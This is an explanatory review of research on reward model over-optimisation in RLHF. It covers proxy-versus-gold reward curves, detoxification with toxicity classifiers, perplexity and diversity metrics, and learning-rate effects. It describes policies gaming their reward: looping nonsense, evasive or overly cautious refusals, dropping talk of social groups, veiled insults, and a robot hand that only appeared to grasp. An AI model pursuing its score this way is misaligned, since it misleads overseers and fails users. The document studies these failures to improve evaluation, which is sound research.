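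The 1.2B and 6B policies reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. This held with both a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one.

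The two policies peaked at the same KL divergence, but the 6B policy's KL divergence grew more slowly per update, so its peak would come later in training. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may be a better model of the human demonstrations it starts from, without optimising harder against the reward model. They tested only two sizes, so they could not rule out a trend over a wider range.

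### Why KL divergence cannot compare PPO with best-of-n

PPO took far more nats of KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n, both to reach the peak in gold reward and to decline from it. Best-of-n only selects among the initial policy's responses, whereas PPO's updates build on one another and move the policy further from where it started.

Some of that movement may have nothing to do with the reward. If a policy drifts towards British spelling and spelling affects neither reward model's scores, the KL divergence rises but both rewards stay the same. A small, well-aimed change could instead alter the gold reward greatly while adding very few nats. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise, although it gives regular trends within one method. A limit of 10 nats that worked for best-of-n would not help in deciding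 when to stop PPO.

The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. PPO initially needed a higher proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward. The extra nats PPO used were therefore not a sign that it had damaged the text more.

### Limits of the synthetic design

All the main results come from one set of instruction-following prompts. Gao and colleagues mention that results looked similar on WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web, but give no detailed analysis. They also used mostly default PPO settings and warn that other settings might produce different trends. The exact values of α and β therefore cannot guide the choice of a learning rate or a stopping point in another project.

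The gold model belonged to the same GPT-3 family as the policies and proxies, and models with similar pretraining may make the same errors. If a policy found text that both reward models overrated, both curves would rise and the result would look like an improvement. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real use.

The experiment also leaves out human error. People sometimes prefer a response that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A proxy trained on such judgements could match its labels perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour. Inconsistent labels would also make the proxy harder to train. Both problems suggest that optimisation against real human preferences could go wrong earlier than the synthetic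 curves indicate, but the experiment cannot show how much earlier.

### Replications with newer models

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) later reproduced the fall in gold reward with PPO. It used a 7B gold model, proxies with 70M or 160M parameters and a 410M policy from the open Pythia family. Training ran for 6,000 PPO steps with a very small KL penalty, and most experiments were repeated with eight random seeds. In the first round of training, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and its average became negative. Larger proxies again gave better results, and retraining the proxy on fresh labels over several rounds prevented the collapse. Because all the models were small, the results are better evidence for the shape of the PPO curve than for any particular stopping point for a large assistant.

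*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also reports over-optimisation under ordinary PPO, with an 8B gold model based on Llama 3 and a much smaller TinyLlama proxy. The gold score began to fall earlier on a dataset where the proxy was less accurate. This agrees with the earlier finding that a better proxy delays the peak, although the dataset differed as well as the proxy's accuracy.

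Best-of-n results are more mixed. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a new way of training reward models, tested responses from 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models on 300 prompts unlike the training data. The proxies came from the Llama family and the 27B gold model was based on Gemma, whereas the original design used the same family for both. Gold reward levelled off or declined beyond 2 nats (only about 19 samples) with several standard proxies, but kept rising over the whole range with the paper's own proxy.

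*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) sampled up to 405 responses per prompt from 2B Gemma models. Of the three reward models tested, the standard Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen responses the highest proxy scores, but the gold model gave those responses the lowest scores. This reproduces the gap between proxy and gold reward but does not show that gold reward fell. Both this result and the APLOT result come from papers promoting an alternative to the standard model, so neither is a neutral estimate of how often standard proxies fail.

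Aouad and colleagues repeated the original design on a larger scale, with a 70B gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses from a 4B model, enough to study best-of-n up to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They also simulated the optimal KL-penalised policy by reweighting the same responses, without training a policy. Under both methods, the highest gold reward grew slowly and regularly with the amount of preference data. They analysed the height of each peak but did not measure the fall beyond it. They write that gold reward in this regime "can plateau or degrade".

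Which of these outcomes occurs can depend on the kind of errors the proxy makes. Suppose the starting policy's responses have gold rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. One proxy ranks them correctly, except that it gives all of the best tenth the same score. As n grows, best-of-n becomes more likely to return a random response from that tenth, so the average gold reward levels off at 0.95 and never falls. Another proxy ranks everything correctly except for a worthless 1% of responses, which it places at the top. The average gold reward is then 0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1). It rises from about 0.50 with one sample to 0.82 with ten, then drops to 0.36 with 100 and almost zero with 1,000.

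*Chasing the Tail* (2025) develops this point mathematically, also assuming evenly spread gold rewards. A proxy that is inaccurate about the highest-scoring responses can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, before performance collapses at a larger one. A proxy that ranks the best responses accurately is enough to guide training well. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues also includes cases where gold reward improves steadily, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers. A gold reward curve that has levelled off may therefore stay level or start to fall.

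### A different training method

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing with Qwen3 models, using online direct preference optimisation (online DPO) instead of PPO. In online DPO, the policy writes two stories for each prompt, a judge model picks the better one, and the update makes the chosen story more probable relative to the rejected one. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, while others gave only the answer. The gold evaluator was a 32B model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

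The researchers compared snapshots of each policy using Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. With a 301-point drop, the gold evaluator would be expected to choose the later snapshot's story over the earlier one's only about 15% of the time. But gold ratings were noisy. Over the last ten of those steps, this run's gold rating fell from 577 to 502, while that of a similar run with an off-the-shelf judge rose from 414 to 542.

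Other runs showed little sign of a fall in gold reward. The six configurations with the highest gold ratings all peaked between steps 420 and 460, near the end of the recorded training, so their gold reward had at most begun to level off. Across eight matched configurations, gold ratings fell from peak to final snapshot by an average of 60 points with answer-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. These averages probably overstate the decline, because the highest of many noisy ratings is partly luck and the measured drop can never be negative.

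Larger judges generally gave better results, as larger proxies had in the PPO experiments. With answer-only judges, a 4B policy's highest gold rating was 1,488 for a 4B judge, 1,549 for an 8B judge and 1,719 for a 14B judge. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8B judge slightly outperformed the 14B one.

The results on policy size differ from those of Gao and colleagues. With reasoning judges, the 8B policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4B policy at around step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end. With answer-only judges, larger policies simply reached higher gold ratings. A stopping point found on a small policy may therefore not suit a large one. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because the earlier one concerns KL divergence and this one concerns training steps. Raychev and colleagues had incomplete information about how their KL measurements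 were processed, so they did not use the measurements to fit a law or set a safe limit. Each curve also comes from a single run.

The gold evaluator also missed some flaws. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated snapshot began with the same line. A person reading several of these stories would notice the repetition at once, but the gold evaluator compared only two stories at a time, so it could still rate such a policy highly.

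## Experiments with toxicity classifiers as the reward

A toxicity classifier is a narrower proxy than the preference models in the previous experiments because it scores a single property of a text. It is usually trained on online comments. The most direct tests of such a classifier as a PPO reward date from 2022 and 2023, with policies of up to 6 billion parameters. Measured toxicity fell in all three studies discussed here, but one of them measured it with the same classifier it used as the reward, and another may have done so.

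### Hugging Face's detoxification study

Hugging Face wrote its tutorial to demonstrate TRL, its software library for training language models with reinforcement learning. The tutorial trained two GPT-Neo models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web, each with a toxicity score. Hugging Face kept only prompts that scored above 0.3 and used 10 to 15 tokens of context.

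The filter matters because PPO learns from differences between rewards, and ordinary prompts lead mostly to harmless continuations with similar rewards. On a subset of RealToxicityPrompts, the 125M model's continuations had a mean toxicity of only 0.020, and three other small models scored lower. Prompts that tend to elicit toxic text produce a wider range of rewards, which gives PPO more information about what to avoid.

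The reward was the raw "neutral" output of a RoBERTa classifier trained to detect hate speech. To test the models, Hugging Face switched to wiki_toxic, a dataset of toxic comments, and had each model add 30 tokens to each of 400 comments.

| Model | Mean toxicity before (standard deviation) | Mean toxicity after (standard deviation) | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.1627 (0.2997) | 0.1148 (0.2506) | −29% | 2.5 |
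| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.1884 (0.3178) | 0.0916 (0.2104) | −51% | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.1699 (0.3033) | 0.1510 (0.2798) | −11% | 0.9 |

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a mean of 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.30 implies that most continuations scored near zero and a minority scored high. The mean therefore depends mainly on how many continuations the classifier flagged.

The last column treats the two sets of 400 scores as independent samples. The drop for the 2.7B model is far too large to be due to chance. For the 6B model, the drop is smaller than its standard error, so the table gives no good evidence that training changed that model's toxicity.

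Hugging Face says a large improvement in the 6B model was unlikely because the original was not trained to be toxic. That does not explain why the 125M model improved more, even though its starting score was slightly lower. The 6B model may also have underfitted, because Hugging Face froze some of the policy's layers and shared them with the reference model to save memory. It suggests unfreezing more layers to improve the result. The largest models also collapsed easily at high learning rates, which limited the size of the updates.

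The table compares only two snapshots, so it cannot show over-optimisation between them, such as text quality peaking halfway through training and then declining. It also has no column for fluency or diversity. Hugging Face recommends that later work compare the detoxified models on diversity and fairness before anyone uses them.

### The classifier behind the toxicity scores

According to the tutorial, the test scores came from the toxicity metric in Hugging Face's evaluation library. The metric's default classifier, listed in Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, is the same RoBERTa model that supplied the reward. If the evaluation used the default settings, it therefore scored the policy with the model the policy was trained against.

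Using the same classifier as the reward and for evaluation hides over-optimisation. Suppose that 16 of every 100 continuations are insults before training, and the classifier detects all of them. Training turns six into harmless sentences and ten into sneers that the classifier misses. Measured toxicity falls from 16% to zero, but a human reader would still judge 10% of the continuations toxic. If the ten had become gibberish instead, the measured result would be the same. Testing on new prompts does not solve this problem, because the classifier makes the same errors on them.

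Hugging Face may have used a different classifier, though. In *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models*, younesbelkada (2023) published a script that uses the same dataset, number of samples (400) and number of new tokens (30) as the tutorial's test. The script replaces the default classifier with da-electra-hatespeech-detection. According to its model card, alexandrainst's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, this model detects whether a Danish text is offensive.

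The choice of the Danish classifier may have come from an example on the measurement card, which uses it to show how to load a classifier other than the default. In that example, the Danish model gives the harmless English sentence "she went to the library" a score of 0.0176 and an English insult 0.0203. The default RoBERTa model gives the same two sentences 0.0002 and 0.8564. In *The example script seems to not work*, ybelkada reported that the Danish example crashed because of a mismatched label. The script loads a modified copy of Hugging Face's metric with a default label that fits the Danish model.

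This doesn't prove that the script produced the published table, since Hugging Face could have used another version. If the evaluation classifier was the RoBERTa model, it missed all the same toxic text as the reward model. The Danish model would have been independent of the reward, but it apparently had little ability to recognise English insults. The large drop for the 2.7B model means that training changed the text in some way that lowered the classifier's toxicity scores, but it is weak evidence that readers would find the text less toxic.

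### A separate judge

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, used different classifiers for the reward and the evaluation. They trained a BERT-based reward classifier on 1.8 million online comments in a dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit. They scored the results with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier that Jigsaw also developed.

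The reward classifier learned six tasks at once: detecting whether a comment was toxic, what type of toxicity it contained, and which genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations it mentioned. Faal and colleagues hoped this would stop the classifier from treating the mere mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments found with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for a version trained only to detect toxicity. The researchers did not train a policy against the simpler version, so the experiment does not show how much the extra tasks improved the policy.

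The policy was the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters. An adaptive KL penalty limited its divergence from the original model, with a target of 18 nats. After each batch, the algorithm raised the penalty coefficient λ if the divergence was above the target and lowered it if below, by at most 1% each time. Doubling λ would take about 70 adjustments, so the penalty could respond only slowly to a sudden drift. The target was also fairly loose. Over a continuation of 20 tokens, 18 nats is 0.9 nats per token, so the policy can make each token it picks about 2.5 times as probable, on average, as in the original model.

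The policy wrote 20 continuations for each of 4,000 held-out prompts, half of them toxic. The chance that at least one of the 20 scored 0.5 or more for toxicity fell from 70% to 4% on the toxic prompts and from 23% to 0.5% on the non-toxic ones. The best alternative method, further training on non-toxic text, reduced it to 45% and 14%, respectively.

A drop this large on a separate classifier is much better evidence than the TRL table. It does not replace human ratings, because the reward model and Perspective were both trained on labelled online comments and may well make some of the same mistakes.

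Faal and colleagues also measured perplexity on prompts that mention particular groups. For six of the seven categories, final perplexity was within about 9% of the original model's, and in four of those it was lower. On prompts about religion, it rose from 71.18 to 95.06. Their table gives the same starting figure for prompts about women, so a copying error may have distorted the comparison. They also claim comparable diversity but report no diversity scores.

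Faal and colleagues print five continuations from a run without the KL penalty, and most end in a loop. After "I see a Black woman with", the policy begins an ordinary phrase and then repeats "the relationship with" until it reaches the length limit. Others repeat a fragment such as "cour" or "Recomm". The paper gives neither the reward nor the perplexity for this run, so the cause is uncertain. If the reward kept rising, the classifier was scoring nonsense as harmless and the policy over-optimised, whereas a falling reward would be better described as a training collapse.

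### A reward for each sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a GPT-2 Large policy with Perspective itself as the reward and compared two versions of that reward. In the ordinary version, the policy receives 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text, after the last token. In the fine-grained version, it receives a reward after every sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus the toxicity of the text including it. Both versions add a KL penalty at each token.

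Suppose a three-sentence text has a toxicity of 0.1 after one sentence, 0.8 after two and 0.7 after three, and that an empty text scores zero. The fine-grained rewards are −0.1, −0.7 and +0.1, which add up to −0.7 because the intermediate scores cancel out. The ordinary reward is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The two totals differ by 1 for every text, so both versions rank texts in the same order, but the fine-grained version also identifies the second sentence as the one that raised the toxicity most.

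Wu and colleagues averaged the results over three training runs. Toxicity here is the highest score among a prompt's four continuations, averaged over the test prompts. The dist-2 score is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, so a higher value means more varied wording.

| System | Toxicity | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 |
| PPO, one reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 |
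| PPO, one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 |

The policy trained with a single reward per text produced more toxic text, and its perplexity rose by 23%, compared with 2% for the policy trained with sentence rewards. Since the two versions rank finished texts identically, the difference must come from how well PPO could learn from them. With one reward per text, an insult in the second sentence also lowers the reward credited to the harmless first sentence, so the update can make both less likely. Some loss of fluency in RLHF may therefore come from updates that also penalise the good parts of a text, which would happen even with an accurate reward. The drawback of sentence rewards is that the reward model has to score each text several times.

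Perspective supplied both the reward and the toxicity scores in this experiment, so the comparison shows which of the two training methods optimised that score more efficiently. It is much weaker evidence that people would find the text less toxic. Wu and colleagues used human evaluation for their separate question-answering task but relied on automatic measures for detoxification.

The toxicity figures in these studies are not comparable, partly because they are based on different numbers of continuations. If each continuation had an independent 10% chance of being toxic, 34% of sets of four and 88% of sets of 20 would contain at least one toxic continuation. Jigsaw also frequently retrains Perspective, so the same text can receive a different score in a later year, as Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in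 Research*.

### Human ratings after detoxification

People and classifiers agree well on the overall effect of detoxification but often disagree about the texts that classifiers still flag as toxic afterwards. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested this with a 1.4B-parameter language model and three methods other than reinforcement learning: filtering toxic documents out of the training data, steering the model during generation, and sampling up to four continuations and choosing among them with a classifier.

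The sampling method is close to best-of-n. It generated up to four continuations, stopping at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, and returned the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. By the best-of-n formula, the KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.64 nats. Even so, the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% to 5%. Welbl and colleagues measured this with Perspective and selected samples with a different classifier, to avoid using Perspective for both.

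For the human evaluation, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations per method. Average human toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods reduced toxicity. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened with stronger detoxification. With the strongest detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective scored as very likely to be toxic were false positives.

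A change in base rates can produce this pattern even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. When 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, 83% of the flagged texts are toxic. Once detoxification has cut the toxic share of outputs to 0.5%, only 18% of the flagged texts are. Further optimisation against the score then mostly removes harmless text. Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether lowering the scores further would make the text any less toxic to human readers.

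Perspective's score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, so a text that scores 0.7 need not be worse than one that scores 0.5. A policy that lowers the score from 0.10 to 0.02 has reduced the estimated probability of toxicity, which may make no difference to a reader. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) states that the developers of toxicity scoring intended it for moderating conversations between people, with human involvement in decisions, and that fully automated use may work poorly as language changes.

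Human ratings are not a perfect standard either. Agreement between raters was only 0.49 for the unmodified model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can reasonably disagree about sarcasm and political anger, for example.

### Classifier errors that a policy can exploit

If the classifier flags harmless text, training pushes the policy away from subjects it should be able to discuss. Harmful or useless responses can still earn a high reward if the classifier fails to flag them.

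Words for social groups are the best-documented source of false positives. These words appear unusually often in abuse in the classifiers' training comments, so the classifiers learn to associate the words themselves with toxicity. Welbl and colleagues found that, for the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations with a Perspective score above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

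A policy trained against such a classifier can raise its reward by changing the subject. In this example, the prompt is about a gay couple, the probabilities are invented, and the reward is 1 minus the classifier's toxicity estimate. The last two columns give the optimal policy at each value of the KL coefficient.

| Continuation | Estimated toxicity | Original model | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
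| Harmless sentence about the couple | 0.30 | 60% | 53% | 15% |
| Sentence about something else | 0.02 | 20% | 45% | 85% |
| Insult | 0.95 | 20% | 2% | under 0.01% |

At λ = 0.3, most of the insults are gone and harmless sentences about the couple are nearly as common as before. Weakening the penalty to 0.1 removes the last few insults, but it mainly makes the model stop talking about the couple. As in the earlier tilted-policy example, the score keeps rising after the useful improvement has ended.

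The examples in Faal and colleagues' paper are consistent with such a shift, although five continuations are far too few to establish one. With the KL penalty on, "Two Asian girls are talking about" leads to a film studio and the key players in its project, and a prompt heading towards an insult leads to an adviser responsible for a team's budget. Without the penalty, several continuations start in the style of a government news report before they break down. Subjects like these are safe for a policy whose only task is to avoid abuse. The paper's toxicity scores for prompts about social groups cannot distinguish a policy that writes politely about a group from one that avoids writing about it.

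Dialect causes similar errors. Welbl and colleagues prompted their most heavily filtered model with tweets in African-American English and in White-aligned English. Perspective classified at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the White-aligned English prompts. Human raters found little toxicity in the continuations for either dialect, with average scores of 0.02 and 0.04 and standard errors about as large. A policy trained on Perspective's score would have been rewarded for avoiding text resembling African-American English, although the raters saw no difference in toxicity.

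Missed insults are harder to document because an evaluation based on a classifier cannot count them. The usual definitions of toxicity focus on rudeness and open abuse. The RoBERTa model behind the TRL reward learned a narrower definition, abusive speech aimed at characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or gender. Welbl and colleagues note that "toxicity" typically leaves out subtler harms, including biases that are visible only across many texts. A policy could therefore lower its toxicity score by replacing a slur with a polite insinuation. None of the three PPO studies tested for this, so how often it happens is unknown.

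Unnatural text is also a problem. A string such as "cour cour cour" is unlike the comments the classifiers were trained on, and it contains no abuse, so they could plausibly label it "neutral".

Evasive answers can also pass a toxicity classifier, because a refusal or a lecture on good behaviour is rarely rude. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes "overly cautious responses" among its examples of reward hacking, in which the policy refuses and then offers general advice. Those policies were trained on general dialogue, where a reward model could in principle have penalised unhelpfulness. A pure toxicity reward has no such penalty, so it does even less to discourage evasive answers.

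### How perplexity measures fluency, and how it misleads

Researchers usually check fluency by having a second language model score the policy's text. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)),

where p is the probability that the second model gives to each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the text was about as hard to predict as a series of random choices among 20 equally likely tokens. Ungrammatical text tends to be hard to predict, so high perplexity often indicates a lack of fluency. But the formula measures predictability, and good writing is not always predictable.

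Repetition can give bad text a low perplexity, which counts as a good score. Suppose a policy writes four tokens, each with a probability of 1%, and then repeats the sequence four more times. Once the pattern is clear, the scoring model may give each repeated token a probability of 90%. The perplexity of the 20 tokens is then 2.7, much lower than for an ordinary sentence. Looping text like that found by Faal and colleagues without a KL penalty could therefore pass a perplexity test, and may score better than the original model's text.

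The opposite error affects good replies to toxic prompts. If a prompt breaks off in the middle of an insult, a model trained on web text assigns a high probability to more abuse. A ten-token continuation might have a perplexity of 20 if it opens with an abusive word that has a probability of 1 in 10. If it opens instead with a civil word that has a probability of 1 in 2,000, that change alone raises the perplexity to 34, even though the sentence is fluent and is what the training was meant to produce.

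Averaging makes these errors worse. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 15 and one has a perplexity of 2,000, the median is 15 but the mean is about 35. The mean makes it look as if fluency has declined everywhere, even though a reader would find 99 of the texts unchanged.

Perplexity also overlaps with the KL penalty. If the reference policy does the scoring and all texts have the same length, then, averaged over the policy's outputs,

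N × log perplexity = KL divergence + entropy of the policy,

where entropy measures how varied the policy's outputs are. Suppose the original model has an entropy of 3 nats per token, so that its own text has a perplexity of about 20. A trained policy with an entropy of 2 nats and a KL divergence of 1 nat per token has the same perplexity. Its effective number of choices per token has meanwhile fallen from about 20 to 7. An unchanged perplexity can therefore hide a large loss of variety.

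Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of their generated text with GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family as the policy and its reference model. The low perplexity of their fine-grained policy partly confirms that the KL penalty kept it close to GPT-2. A scoring model from another family would have been a more independent check.

Other detoxification results show why diversity should be measured alongside perplexity. *UniDetox* (2025) trains models on synthetic detoxifying text without reinforcement learning. Both of its settings for GPT-2 XL kept perplexity close to the original model's, but the setting with the higher learning rate, which had the lowest toxicity, also reduced diversity. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists results for GPT-2 Large in which PPO has a perplexity of 14 and a dist-2 diversity score of 0.80. Four of the five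 methods that steer generation without retraining the whole model have higher perplexities, between 30 and 60, but also higher dist-2 scores, between 0.82 and 0.86. The figures appear to come from several papers, so small differences mean little, but ranking the methods by perplexity alone would ignore the lower diversity of the PPO text.

Dist-2 detects repetition easily. A 21-word text that repeats "the relationship with" has 20 two-word sequences, only three of them distinct, so its score is 0.15. However, calculating the score within each response doesn't detect a policy that gives every prompt the same well-written answer. To detect that, researchers also have to calculate it across pooled responses to different prompts.

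Some studies measure how well the trained model predicts text that people wrote. Welbl and colleagues found that strong filtering of the training data made their 1.4B model predict such text about as poorly as an unfiltered model with a third of its parameters. Much of the damage was on toxic text, where the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose by 34%, compared with 7% for the least toxic documents. Human raters noticed little difference in the generated text. None of the methods differed from the original model by more than 4% in grammar, comprehensibility or consistency with the prompt.

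This test can also miss serious damage, because a model can almost stop writing about a group while its perplexity on text about that group hardly changes. Suppose a filter accepts each text that mentions women with a probability of 1%, and accepts all other texts. It makes each text about women at most 100 times less probable, which adds at most log 100 = 4.6 nats to its loss. For a 100-token document, that is 0.046 nats per token, or a 5% rise in perplexity. Welbl and colleagues prove the general bound: if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on an N-token document rises by at most −(log ε)/N per token.

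### A minimum sound evaluation

Perspective scores are still a standard measure in this field. For example, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) counts an output as toxic when its score exceeds 50%. These scores are useful for a first check, but a policy trained with a classifier as the reward needs at least four more safeguards.

Researchers should evaluate the model with a second classifier that they did not use for training or for deciding when to stop. Ideally, its training data and labelling rules also differ from those of the reward classifier, since two classifiers trained on similar comments may make the same mistakes. Researchers should score the original and trained models at the same time, because a commercial classifier may change between tests.

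Human raters should see the prompt and the complete continuation without knowing which model wrote it. They need to judge readability and relevance as well as toxicity. They should rate a random sample of the texts that the classifier did not flag, to find missed insults, evasions and nonsense, because the flagged texts can only reveal false alarms. If researchers oversample high-scoring texts, they have to weight the ratings to compensate, as Welbl and colleagues did.

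The evaluation should measure diversity both within responses and across prompts. For prompts about social groups, it should also record whether the continuation stays on the subject. This is the simplest way to distinguish a model that has learned to discuss a group politely from one that has learned to avoid the subject.

The prompts should be ones the policy wasn't trained on, and should include harmless ones, since a policy can respond well to provocative prompts but become dull or evasive on others. Continuations should end at a sentence boundary. Welbl and colleagues found that a fixed token limit can cut a word short, leaving letters that spell an obscenity and trigger the classifier.

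A test would also need about 3,700 independent continuations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as small as the one reported for GPT-J at the usual 5% significance level. Hugging Face used 400. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing their scores prompt by prompt could reduce the number needed, because some prompts lead any model to produce abusive text.

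## Experiments on the learning rate

The learning rate and the number of updates largely determine how far a run moves along the gold-reward curve. A high rate may also change the curve itself, if large, coarse updates damage the text in ways that small ones do not, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

### How the learning rate sets the distance

Suppose every update adds the same vector, ηu, to the policy's weights. After T updates the weights have moved by Δ = ηTu. For a small displacement, the KL divergence from the starting policy is approximately

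KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ = ½ (ηT)² uᵀFu,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly each combination of weight changes alters the policy's output probabilities. KL divergence starts at its minimum, zero, so the squared term is the first that matters. The distance d is therefore proportional to ηT. Doubling the learning rate or the number of updates doubles d and quadruples the KL divergence.

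This fits the roughly quadratic growth in KL divergence that Gao and colleagues measured without a KL penalty. They used only one set of PPO settings, so their runs test how KL divergence depends on T but not on η. The usual optimiser, Adam, makes the dependence on η plausible. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size, so a typical weight moves by at most about η per update. Doubling η therefore doubles the steps, whereas doubling every reward changes them very little when there is no KL penalty.

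Most runs depart from the rule. If each update pointed in a random direction, the updates would partly cancel, and d would grow with η√T. KL divergence would then grow in proportion to the number of updates, and tripling the learning rate would have the same effect as making nine times as many updates.

The learning rate schedule also affects how far the policy moves. If the rate falls linearly from η to zero over T updates, the rates add up to about ηT/2. The first half of the run covers three quarters of the distance, so stopping halfway avoids only a quarter of it. With clipping, later passes over a batch move the policy less than the first pass does. A KL penalty eventually balances the reward gradient, and after that further updates barely increase d.

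### A worked example

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for PPO, R = d(α − β log d), gives the gold reward at each of these distances. This example uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, and assumes that each update at η = 10⁻⁶ adds 0.01 to d. The curve peaks at d ≈ 4.48, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

| Learning rate | Gold reward after 100 updates | After 448 updates | After 1,000 updates | Updates needed to reach the peak |
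|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 4,482 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 | 1.79 | 0.79 | 448 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.68 | −0.53 | −10.8 | 149 |

At 10⁻⁶, the policy has underfitted after 100 updates, reaches its best gold reward after 448, and has over-optimised by 1,000. A developer who tripled the rate but kept the length at 448 updates would end with a policy worse than the one training started from. With a rate of 10⁻⁷, the same developer would see gold reward still rising after 1,000 updates and might conclude that the reward model was safe to optimise against. (The −10.8 extrapolates the curve so far beyond its peak that only its sign means much.)

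Every row has the same peak, 1.79, because the example assumes that gold reward depends only on d. Under that assumption, stopping earlier could prevent any harm from a high learning rate.

### Runs with a KL penalty, an entropy bonus or neither

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained policies at several learning rates, although their main question was whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. They trained with RLOO, which keeps PPO's clipping but, instead of using a value model, compares each response with other responses to the same prompt.

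The two kinds of regularisation change the reward for a response y as follows:

KL penalty: r(y) − λ(log π(y) − log π_ref(y))

entropy bonus: r(y) − (c/|y|) log π(y)

Here π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy, |y| the number of tokens and c the size of the bonus. Both formulas favour responses that are improbable under the policy, but only the KL penalty also lowers the reward for responses that are improbable under the reference policy. For example, if each token of a garbled ten-token response has a probability of 10% under the policy and 0.01% under the reference policy, the KL penalty with λ = 0.05 deducts 3.5 points, while the entropy bonus with c = 0.05 adds 0.1.

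Çağatan and Akgün tried six values of c. They measured quality by how often GPT-4o-mini chose each policy's summaries over the dataset's reference summaries.

| Policy | KL penalty, η = 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, η = 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, η = 10⁻⁷ | Entropy bonus, η = 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | stable | over-optimised | stable, win rate above the starting model's | not run |
| 2.8B | stable | over-optimised | over-optimised, win rate no better than the starting model's | over-optimised, win rate no better than the starting model's |
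| 6.9B | stable | over-optimised | stable | not run |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the 1B policy without the bonus had a win rate similar to the best runs with it. The low learning rate, rather than the bonus, therefore kept this policy stable. This fits the worked example, since training for the same length at a tenth of the rate moves the policy about a tenth as far. Nobody continued the 10⁻⁷ runs for ten times as long, so they might have failed in the same way with more training.

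The 2.8B results show that a low learning rate is not enough by itself to prevent over-optimisation. With the entropy bonus, this policy failed even at one-twentieth of the rate that worked well with a KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün also tightened the clip range from 0.2 to 0.0001, but the KL divergence between consecutive policies still increased during training, and the policy over-optimised. Even a clip range this tight does not reduce the size of the first update on each new batch.

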